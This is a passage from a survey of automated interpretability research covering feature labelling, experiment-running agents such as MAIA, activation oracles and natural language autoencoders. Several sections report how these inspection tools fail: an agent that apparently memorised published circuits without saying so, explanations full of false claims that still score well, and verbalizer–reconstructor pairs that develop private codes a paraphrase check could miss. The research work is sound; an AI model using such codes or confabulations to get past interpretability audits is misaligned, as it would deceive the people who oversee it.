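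A feature may have a function even if no word clearly describes it. In an attention module, each token has a query and a key, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much the first attends to the second. Liu and Deng calculated how each feature's direction would change the queries and keys in the next layer. They then removed features selected by this calculation and compared the effect on attention with the effect of removing other features of similar size. The typical effect was at least 43 times as large for queries and 9 times as large for keys. A label such as "active on legal text" or a list of promoted words would not describe this influence on attention.

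They tested the semantic features in the same way. On the text that activated each feature most, they set the feature to zero and measured the change in the logit of its top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for a non-semantic feature of similar size that was active at the same position. This comparison favours the semantic feature because it uses that feature's own top token, but the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary also shifted far more when the semantic feature was set to zero.

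Single features can have measurable and predictable effects, although Huang and colleagues found no single neuron that could change an answer. The two results are compatible because shifting one token's logit is much easier than changing the model's answer.

### Asking a model what it sees in a blank image

Vision encoders have no vocabulary to project onto, but some pass their output to a language model as part of a vision-language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that strengthening a single feature in the encoder can make such a model respond as if the picture contained, for example, a panda.

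Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use this effect to name features. They give the model a plain white image and add the feature's direction d to the encoder's activation h at every position:

h ← h + α · d,

where α sets the strength. They then ask the model to describe the element highlighted in the image, and the answer becomes the label. Nobody has to collect activating images, although the researchers did use 500 features to choose α.

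They compared these labels with ones the same model wrote after seeing the five images that most activated the feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active. A hybrid method steers the model while showing it those images. The table gives results for a middle layer of Gemma 3's vision encoder. The overlap score compares the regions where the feature is active with the regions that an image segmentation model matches to the label. The other two scores use pictures generated from the label.

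| Method | Overlap (IoU) | AUC | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 |
| Top images | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.364 |
| Both together | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.505 |

Steering alone is competitive on overlap but clearly worse on AUC. Combining it with the top images improves results on every measure and takes almost no extra computation. The AUC is essentially the one CoSy uses, so it can also favour narrow labels.

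Steering can correct a label that names an animal when the feature responds to the background. The top images for one feature led to the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of thin, intertwined branches with berries. Birds often sit on branches, so a model that sees only the top images may name the bird. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features in another model, InternVL3, for which the two methods' overlap scores differed most. In 125 cases, steering described a background while the label from the heatmaps named an animal. When they hid the inactive parts of the images instead of using heatmaps, the number fell to 19, so much of the problem comes from how the images are shown. They counted disagreements in this direction only, so the count doesn't show how often steering made the opposite mistake.

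Label quality also depends on the language model. With the same vision encoder, the AUC and the mean activation both improved as the language model grew from 4 billion to 12 billion and then 27 billion parameters. A poor label may therefore mean that the language model failed to describe the encoder's output.

But when shown the white image without steering, the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, described a stylised bird in flight, while the two smaller models correctly described a blank space. A fluent answer therefore doesn't prove that the feature caused it. As a check, the researchers steered with random directions of the same length. The resulting labels had an AUC of 0.44, compared with 0.69 for real features in the same test, so most of the labels' success comes from the features.

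### Pushing a unit too far

No photograph activates one feature at full strength in every patch with nothing else in view. Steering a language model can produce similarly unnatural activations, because researchers often hold a feature at a high value on every token when it would normally be active on only a few. Gur-Arieh and colleagues limited the steering strength by setting how far it could shift the model's next-token probabilities. When they doubled the larger of their two limits, a feature for buying things made the model repeat "purchase" over and over. Such text makes the label easy to guess but reveals little about what the feature does in normal use. The same concern applies when researchers edit an explanation, convert it back into an activation and steer with it.

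Weaker interventions keep the model closer to normal operation. Setting a sparse autoencoder feature to zero gives it the value it usually has, and an interchange intervention uses values that the model produced on a real prompt, though perhaps never in that combination. But removing a feature shows its effect only where it was active. Liu and Deng tested each semantic feature on the text that activated it most, so its effect at ordinary activation levels could be smaller or different.

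Even a clear effect may not show what the unit usually does. Steering the business feature in a recipe might produce sentences about war, but the feature may never be active in recipes. To find out what it normally does, a researcher would have to turn it off across a range of texts in which it is active and check whether "war" becomes less likely.

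## Agents that plan and run the experiments

In most of the experiments so far, researchers fixed the procedure in advance and used a language model only to supply labels, test inputs or judgements. An agent is a language model that also chooses the procedure. Given a question and a set of tools, it works in rounds, proposing hypotheses, running an experiment and reading the result before it revises, tests again or stops. A one-pass explainer sees a fixed batch of evidence and answers once. The method that Han and colleagues used to narrow "n't" to "can't" was already a simple agent, but the only kind of experiment it ran was to write a text and measure the activation.

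### MAIA and the bow tie

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, the best-known agent for vision models. It is built on OpenAI's GPT-4V, which writes short Python programs that call tools. One tool returns the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate a unit most, with the active regions highlighted. Others generate pictures from text or edit existing ones, for example by replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt. MAIA can also ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which has not seen the hypotheses, to describe pictures or summarise what they share. MAIA logs results for use in later rounds.

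MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA studied one neuron. The photographs that activated the neuron most showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks, so MAIA proposed facial expressions, chins and neckties as explanations. It then made pictures to test each one. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face raised the neuron's activation. MAIA could not have separated the explanations using the original photographs alone, because ties and necks appear together in them.

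### Do the experiments improve the labels?

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 units in each of three networks. Eight interpretability researchers used the same tools on a quarter of the units. They needed a median of seven interactions per unit and up to 39 for hard ones.

To score the labels from MAIA, MILAN and the researchers, GPT-4 used each label to write prompts for pictures that should or shouldn't activate the unit. All the prompts for a unit went into one pool. For each label, another copy of GPT-4 picked the seven prompts that fit best and the seven that fit worst, and an image generator made pictures from them. Pooling helps expose incomplete labels. If a unit responds to trains and dogs but its label mentions only trains, a dog picture may turn up among the seven that shouldn't activate it. The table shows the average activation on the pictures that fit.

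| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO, a vision transformer | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP's image encoder | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA beats MILAN everywhere, but in two networks it barely beats CLIP-Dissect, which labels a whole layer in one pass. In those two, activations are lower on pictures that don't fit CLIP-Dissect's labels than on pictures that don't fit MAIA's, so CLIP-Dissect's labels separate fitting from non-fitting pictures slightly better. MAIA's large lead over CLIP-Dissect in DINO comes almost entirely from a single layer.

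The researchers' labels also helped other people predict more accurately what activates a unit. Crowd workers read a label and chose which of four sets of photographs activated the unit. For ResNet-152, they were right 85% of the time with the researchers' labels, 79% with MAIA's and 66% with MILAN's, and the three ranked in the same order for the other networks. But on artificial units with known concepts, such as "dog, but only with a leash", judges preferred MAIA's label to a researcher's in 53% of comparisons.

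Experiments made a clearer difference with a dog-breed classifier. Each breed usually appeared against one type of background in the training pictures, but the pairings were different in the test pictures. MAIA examined 50 informative neurons and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A new classifier using only those 22 reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for the original network. Selecting neurons by MILAN's labels gave 78.6%, and selecting them by GPT-4V's labels from the top pictures alone gave 69.0%.

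MAIA's best-known failure is confirmation bias. In one run, it generated an underwater picture that activated a unit more than any of the photographs did, then described the unit in terms specific to that picture without testing further. The instruction to update its hypotheses only when activations are higher than before may encourage this. To limit the problem, MAIA asks a fresh copy of GPT-4V for descriptions. The image tools also sometimes fail, for instance by editing the wrong object, and a bad picture can lead MAIA to a wrong label.

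Later systems have kept the design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts it to a newer model and lets programs reuse results from earlier rounds. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact version with local models and up to 25 rounds per concept.

### Six published circuits

A circuit is a set of components in a network that together perform a task. Many of these components are attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention module. Each head has its own weights for choosing which tokens to read and what to copy from them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could rediscover what researchers had reported about the components of six circuits.

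| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient of a gift | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 |
| Name the recipient of a gift | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Give a later year | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 |
| Give an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 |
| Say what a box contains | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 |

The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, could see which tokens a head attends to and which words the head's output promotes. It could also copy a component's activation from one prompt into another, as in the interchange interventions of Huang and colleagues. In each round it analysed the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and proposed new experiments, often with prompts it wrote itself.

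In one run, the agent examined head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go out and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". According to the published account, this head copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The first results showed that the head attends strongly to the recipient. The agent then tested whether the head needs a verb of giving, whether the order of the names matters, and what happens with three people. It concluded that the head promotes the name of the person who isn't acting, but doesn't do this for companies. It also remarked that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested.

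GPT-5 then judged which published description each explanation matched. Claude also grouped the components by shared function, and Haklay and colleagues compared these groups with the published ones. Over three runs, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component.

In a one-pass version used for comparison, the same model was given a fixed set of results from the same tools and immediately asked for an explanation. Both versions agreed with the experts fairly well but not consistently, and the agent was no better overall.

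### Four problems with the comparison

The published answer may itself be doubtful. One head in Pythia-160M was labeled a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 examples of general text. The label might still fit the head within the original task. They also used 500 examples of the box task to check a group of 40 heads in its circuit that supposedly fetch the right object, and some did not behave as described.

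Claude may also have memorised the answers. When asked directly, it listed the heads in the GPT-2 recipient circuit and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the circuit. This would have been easy to miss, because during the analysis Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still made mistakes.

Other answers could be guessed. Claude did not recognise the box circuit, but there are few plausible ways to look up what is in a box, and from one example sentence it produced an account broadly similar to the published one.

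To see whether the experiments mattered at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results for the GPT-2 recipient circuit:

result shown = (1 − α) · true result + α · shuffled result.

Accuracy hardly changed until α passed about 0.7, then fell sharply for both versions. Memory alone can't explain the fall. The flat stretch is harder to interpret, because Claude may have relied on memory or may have recovered the pattern despite the noise.

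The last problem is that comparing final answers gives no credit for good experiments. The agent tested its hypotheses on new kinds of sentences, which the one-pass version could not do, but this did not count toward its score.

### Swapping heads instead of asking experts

Haklay and colleagues also devised a test that needs no published answer. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it writes. The distance between two heads is

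d = ½ (change from swapping attention + change from swapping output),

where each change is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the next-token probabilities before and after the swap. It is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

A good grouping puts heads close to others in their group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other heads in its group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. If the head is in the wrong group and the distances are reversed, it is −0.6. The table shows averages over heads and, for the two versions of the system, over runs.

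| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Recipient, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronym | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colour | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both versions beat random groups, and again neither is clearly better. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree more with the experts, but in the Pythia circuit there was almost no relationship.

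However, the test measures how Claude grouped the heads, not how it described them. If Claude had grouped the right heads together and called them all "punctuation heads", the score would have been the same. Two heads might also do the same job but depend on differently arranged inputs, so swapping them would break both. This may be one reason even the published groups score no higher than 0.21.

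### Circuits with no published answer to remember

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided the memory problem by using 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The programs give the correct role of each of the 163 components.

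The agent HyVE observes a component, proposes a role and tests it with an intervention, trying up to three hypotheses. It chose the right one of five general roles for 67 to 79% of components, depending on which of four language models it used, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. It described the whole circuit's task correctly in 83% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 75% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 63% with GPT-5.4 and 25% with a smaller Qwen model.

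Removing the testing step lowered Gemini's result to 69% and Claude's to 65%, with little change for the other two. Haklay and colleagues compared who chose the experiments, and even their one-pass version received results from interventions, so this does not contradict their finding. Models also need to carry out the tests they choose. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error.

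HyVE also explained ten components of a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Raters judged eight explanations correct when HyVE used Claude, six when it used GPT-5.4 and only one when it used Gemini, which had described the artificial circuits best. Gemini often mistook signals that accompany the answer for causes of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but success on small artificial circuits doesn't guarantee success on a real one.

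### Agents for dictionary features

Other agents of 2026 work on sparse autoencoder features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that revises a one-pass label up to four times and ranks all the versions on seven measures. In one case, the first label mentioned technology and troubleshooting but not that the text was informal French, which the revisions added. A revised label ranked highest for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But if all five labels were equally good, one of the four revisions would rank highest 80% of the time, so these results are little evidence that revision helps in general.

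*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature does to the output, and how the two are connected. The score for the input description combines how often matching texts activate the feature with how often near misses don't. DAFI's first attempts scored 82.1% and its final descriptions 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for the method of Han and colleagues. Part of this lead is expected, because DAFI uses this kind of score to decide what to revise. Among features whose input and output descriptions were both reliable, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%, as with the business feature that promotes "war".

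*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the reverse task, giving ten agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and asking them to find the best feature for it among 131,072. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 at separating texts about the concept from near misses and unrelated texts, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. The gap was wider for steering the model towards the concept, where the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts' features 57.8. The agents could measure activations during the search but could not try steering, and some of the experts' features came from public steering presets. The steering gap may therefore be due more to the tools than to the agents' reasoning, although Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their measurements. More tools might not close the gap, since Barez and colleagues report no clear gains from giving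 agents activation oracles, which describe activations in words.

### What a match with experts can certify

An agent's match with an expert account is good evidence of its ability when the account is right and the agent could neither remember nor guess it. Khan and colleagues' artificial circuits come close to meeting these conditions, but even there a correct answer doesn't show how the agent got it. On 31 of the circuits, they compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, using the same language model. Each described the task correctly 76.7% of the time. Claude Code ran an intervention on only 15 circuits, relied on observation for 12, and worked out the task for the other four from the examples without loading the network.

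A mismatch is also ambiguous, as the previous-token head shows. Experts and agents use mostly the same tools, so a misleading result from one tool can lead both to the same wrong answer.

If nobody has explained a component before, readers can't compare the agent's explanation with an expert's. They have to judge the agent's experiments by checking whether the code ran, whether the intervention could have refuted the hypothesis, and whether the explanation predicts the results of new tests. Khan and colleagues therefore want failed and unfinished experiments to stay visible, so that people can review them along with the final answer.

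## Training a model to put activations into words

Dozens of sparse autoencoder features or hundreds of thousands of neurons can be active at a single token. Even with a correct label for each one, a person would still have to work out what the whole activation represents. A verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as input and describes it in text. Its output is easy to read, but a language model can write fluently about a vector it cannot interpret, so researchers have to find out how much of the description comes from the activation.

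### Putting an activation into a prompt

The simplest verbalizers need no training. Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, run a model on some text and save the activation at one token. They then run a model on a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and insert the saved activation into that run. If the model can decode the activation, it should complete the sentence with the city mentioned in the first text.

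In practice this is unreliable. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes an attempt to recover the topics of scientific papers from activations in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When given a prompt requesting a document's topic, with the activation in place of the document, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt instead introduced a scientific abstract for the model to write, the model produced text weakly related to the right paper, but 100 of 500 outputs became repetitive. One probable reason is that the model was never given middle-layer activations in place of words during training.

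### Questions with known answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a model for the task instead. They gave the model under study a prompt with an extra instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations. GPT wrote questions and answers about the instruction. Pan and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of the model under study to give these answers when it received the activations and a question. The copy never saw the text of the instruction, so it had to rely on the activations.

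*Activation Oracles* extends this approach with more varied training data. An activation oracle receives a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first three question marks is a placeholder for one activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the activation v to the vector h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations from different layers all arrive at the same relative strength.

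The training data had about a million examples. It combined Pan and colleagues' questions with yes-or-no questions about texts and a task that needs no labels, in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one graphics processor.

The tests were much harder than the training. In one, researchers fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-9B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle was not trained on activations from fine-tuned models, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that examines the model's internals. In another test, the target models had learned facts about 100 invented people. The prompt contained only a person's name, and the oracle had to state, for example, the person's favourite food. The accuracy of oracles for the open models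 rose from about 5% without training to 14% with the full training data, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

So oracles can recover some information that is not in the text. But most of these answers were wrong, and an oracle gives wrong answers as readily as right ones because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

### Answers that need no activation

A verbalizer can also answer correctly without using anything that the target model added to the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this by giving an ordinary copy of the model the original text and a question about a fact, such as a country's currency, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the copy averaged 0.64, the same as a verbalizer trained by Pan and colleagues' method and well above Patchscopes at 0.38.

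Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. Answering from this reconstructed text worked about as well as the trained verbalizer on most kinds of questions. A verbalizer could therefore do well on such a benchmark by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge. When they gave the target model and the verbalizer different knowledge, the verbalizer often reported its own knowledge instead of the target model's.

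Their test with invented people avoids this problem because only the target model has learned the facts. On their version of the test, verbalizers trained with Pan and colleagues' method did not do significantly better than chance. *Activation Oracles* reports better results, which suggest that varied training helps, but it used a re-created dataset, so the results aren't directly comparable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists hallucination and vagueness among the main problems. It proposes remedies such as feeding in activations from several layers at once and training on text that the target model wrote.

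### From a feature's direction to its label

A verbalizer can also explain a single sparse autoencoder feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) adds the feature's dictionary direction to a fixed prompt partway through a Gemma 3 model and trains the later layers to write the feature's label. The earlier layers stay unchanged so that the direction keeps its meaning. The verbalizer is not given any texts that activate the feature. The training labels come from Neuronpedia, and a language model first removes the vague or poorly supported ones.

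A judge model scores each explanation of a new feature by whether it agrees with the one on Neuronpedia. Explanations from the largest verbalizer, which has 27 billion parameters and was trained on 48,000 labels, agreed for 52.3% of features that met the same quality standard as the training data. Agreement was 1.6% without training and 36.4% after training on 1,500 labels. The next table shows agreement after training on 12,000 labels for the earliest and latest layers tested.

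| Verbalizer | Earliest layer | Latest layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 19.6% | 3.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| 27 billion parameters | 48.1% | 24.5% |

A direction that enters late leaves the verbalizer fewer layers to process it, which may explain the drop. But each layer also has its own dictionary, and some dictionaries may be harder to explain.

The largest verbalizer also worked on a second dictionary for the same layer without further training, so it had not just memorised labels. When Meng and colleagues added a direction for "love and enthusiasm" and one for "coffee and its contexts" together, the verbalizer produced "love of coffee". Reversing a direction gave a related meaning rather than an opposite one. For example, reversing the direction for "lessons learned" produced "lesson plan". These are selected examples, but they suggest that the text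 depends on the direction.

Agreement with Neuronpedia is only a rough measure of accuracy, because its labels are themselves guesses based on activating texts. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the verbalizer's was "forever". The feature's most active token was always "forever", so the verbalizer's label was more exact. But a verbalizer trained on Neuronpedia's labels can also learn their mistakes. He and colleagues guarded against this by also training their similar explainer on how strongly the features responded to new texts.

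### Rebuilding the activation from the description

These trained verbalizers all learn from answers or labels that researchers already have, but nobody has a list of everything a model represents at each token. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, is trained without one. A description scores highly if a second model can rebuild the activation from it (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

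An NLA starts from two copies of the target model. One, the activation verbalizer, receives a prompt asking for four or five snippets of text about a vector, with the activation in place of one token. The other, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It receives the verbalizer's text, but not the original activation or the text that the target model was processing. A learned linear map with an offset then turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

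All activations are first rescaled to length one. Training then minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared error between the original activation h and its reconstruction ĥ, which sparse autoencoders also use. The reconstruction score is again the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where 0 is no better than guessing the mean activation and 1 is perfect.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the verbalizer's texts as inputs and the true activations as targets. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through the sampling of words. In the open-model version, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reward for each is the negative of the squared error in the activation reconstructed from it. Training then makes the explanations with above-average rewards more likely.

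Here is a made-up activation, (0.6, 0.8), from a rhyme about a rabbit, with three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Reconstruction | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a rhyme about a rabbit | 0.8, 0.6 | −0.08 |
| a rhyme about a hare | 0.28, 0.96 | −0.128 |
| a clause in a contract | 1, 0 | −0.80 |

The average reward is −0.336, so training makes the first two explanations more likely and the third less likely. The second is false, but it leads the reconstructor close enough to the right vector to earn an above-average reward.

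The loss does not require the verbalizer to write readable text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with unmodified copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and some early runs ended in garbled text even though FVE rose. They therefore begin with a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that stop at a random point and lists what a language model would be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the summaries. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from this style.

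The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so the gains slow down. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors. Using an NLA is also slow, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it explains.

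One advantage over an activation oracle is that nobody has to think of the right question. A question also gives the model material for a made-up answer. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording the questions shifted the scores of question-answering verbalizers by about 10%. One verbalizer, asked about a model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

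NLAs for two open models are available on Neuronpedia. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave one of the verbalizers the directions of sparse autoencoder features, a kind of input it had not trained on, and sometimes got passable labels. They also tried to score existing labels by turning each one into a vector with the reconstructor and comparing it with the feature's direction, but the scores were almost always very low. They call the trial unscientific and don't know why the labelling works at all.

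### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's explanation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. Editing an explanation is one way to test whether it is related to the model's behaviour.

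The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into two vectors, and the difference between them,

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original),

gave a direction for steering. They rescaled it and added it to the model's real activation at the line break only. Using the difference cancels much of the reconstruction error that both vectors share.

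When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did so consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

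The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the steering might just make that word more likely, whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number although the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at one token of the formula and steered with the difference. Odd answers became much more common, and steering with a random vector had a smaller effect. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface.

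### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code in which the words' ordinary meaning hardly matters. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the explanations before giving them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening them to two or three sentences lowered FVE a lot, but shortening also removes information. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on what the text means, not on its exact wording.

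The explanations often contain false claims, though. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 explanations into separate claims and check each one against the original text. Claims about the theme were right 64% of the time, claims about named people or things 28%, and details such as quotations 24%. The false claims were usually still related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a royal chronicle that the passage did not mention.

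Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims in the final explanation were more often true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated false ones. But these differences were noisy, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any single claim. They advise reading the explanations for recurring themes and treating them as hypotheses, as they did when they used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 before its release.

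All these error rates are for claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading the text. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects can't be checked this way, and their error rate could be quite different.

### A warm start on false descriptions

If the reconstruction score depended on truth, an NLA that began with false descriptions should either learn to write true ones or fail. Other researchers tested this on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, using Anthropic's released code. In one version, they asked Claude to make every statement in the warm-start summaries false. They compared the resulting NLA with a normally trained one and had another Claude model check the claims against the original texts.

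| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but more than 99% of the second system's claims were still false. It also made the normal system less truthful than it had been after its warm start. No one could tell from the two final FVE scores alone which system had learned from false summaries.

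One possible reason is that a few true details account for most of the score. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when instructed to write falsehoods, and the last paragraph of an NLA explanation is about that word. An NLA trained on only the last paragraph of the summaries reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in a consistent way, so the reconstructor can learn what they usually accompany. In the made-up example above, "hare" would work as well as "rabbit" if the verbalizer always wrote "hare" for rabbits.

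Training removes text that doesn't help with reconstruction. In another version, every warm-start summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and this sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 training steps. A fixed sentence uses some of the explanation's limited space without giving any information about the activation, whereas a false claim that varies with the activation can help with reconstruction.

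The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration. Its truth rates are far below those for Opus 4.6, although the Opus NLA had a lower FVE, about 0.61. The 7.6% figure may therefore be a poor guide to the best NLAs. But the experiment shows that an NLA can reconstruct activations well even when almost none of its claims are true.

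### Useful explanations full of false claims

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) also found a fall in truthfulness when they trained NLAs on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. False or unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims for their Claude models, so the trend may depend on the model or on how strictly the judge assesses claims.

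Lek and colleagues also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The original text supported fewer than a quarter of the claims in their explanations. For a passage stating that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation gave several invented names, including Kristopher Ellis. Yet a judge model that saw only the explanations correctly answered 79 to 86% of questions about the text's topic, tense and other properties, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. An explanation can evidently get a name wrong and still convey that the passage is about someone's real name.

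In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much specific claims affect the score. Dingeto replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative in explanations from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA and reran the reconstructor. The reconstruction clearly worsened for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Hiding the content words made the score collapse, but paraphrasing did not, which suggests that the reconstructor relies on the gist. Simple probes recovered much less about specific facts than about the gist, so many of the details may not be in the activation at all.

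Dingeto did find private codes in artificial stories with known facts. The verbalizer used false words that its own reconstructor relied on, but a separately trained reconstructor mostly did not. A paraphrasing test could miss such a code. If the pair uses "mirror" to stand for a lamp, a French translation will still contain the word for "mirror", and the original reconstructor may still decode it as a lamp. Testing with an independent reconstructor would be a useful addition to Anthropic's checks, though Dingeto demonstrated these codes only in artificial stories.

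The reconstruction score can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. An explanation that says "right or left" rules out half of the possibilities. But the reconstructor must return one vector of length one, and its lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of the remaining possibilities. Right and left average to zero, so the error is 2, exactly as it was with no explanation. The verbalizer therefore gains nothing by giving this true but partial information.

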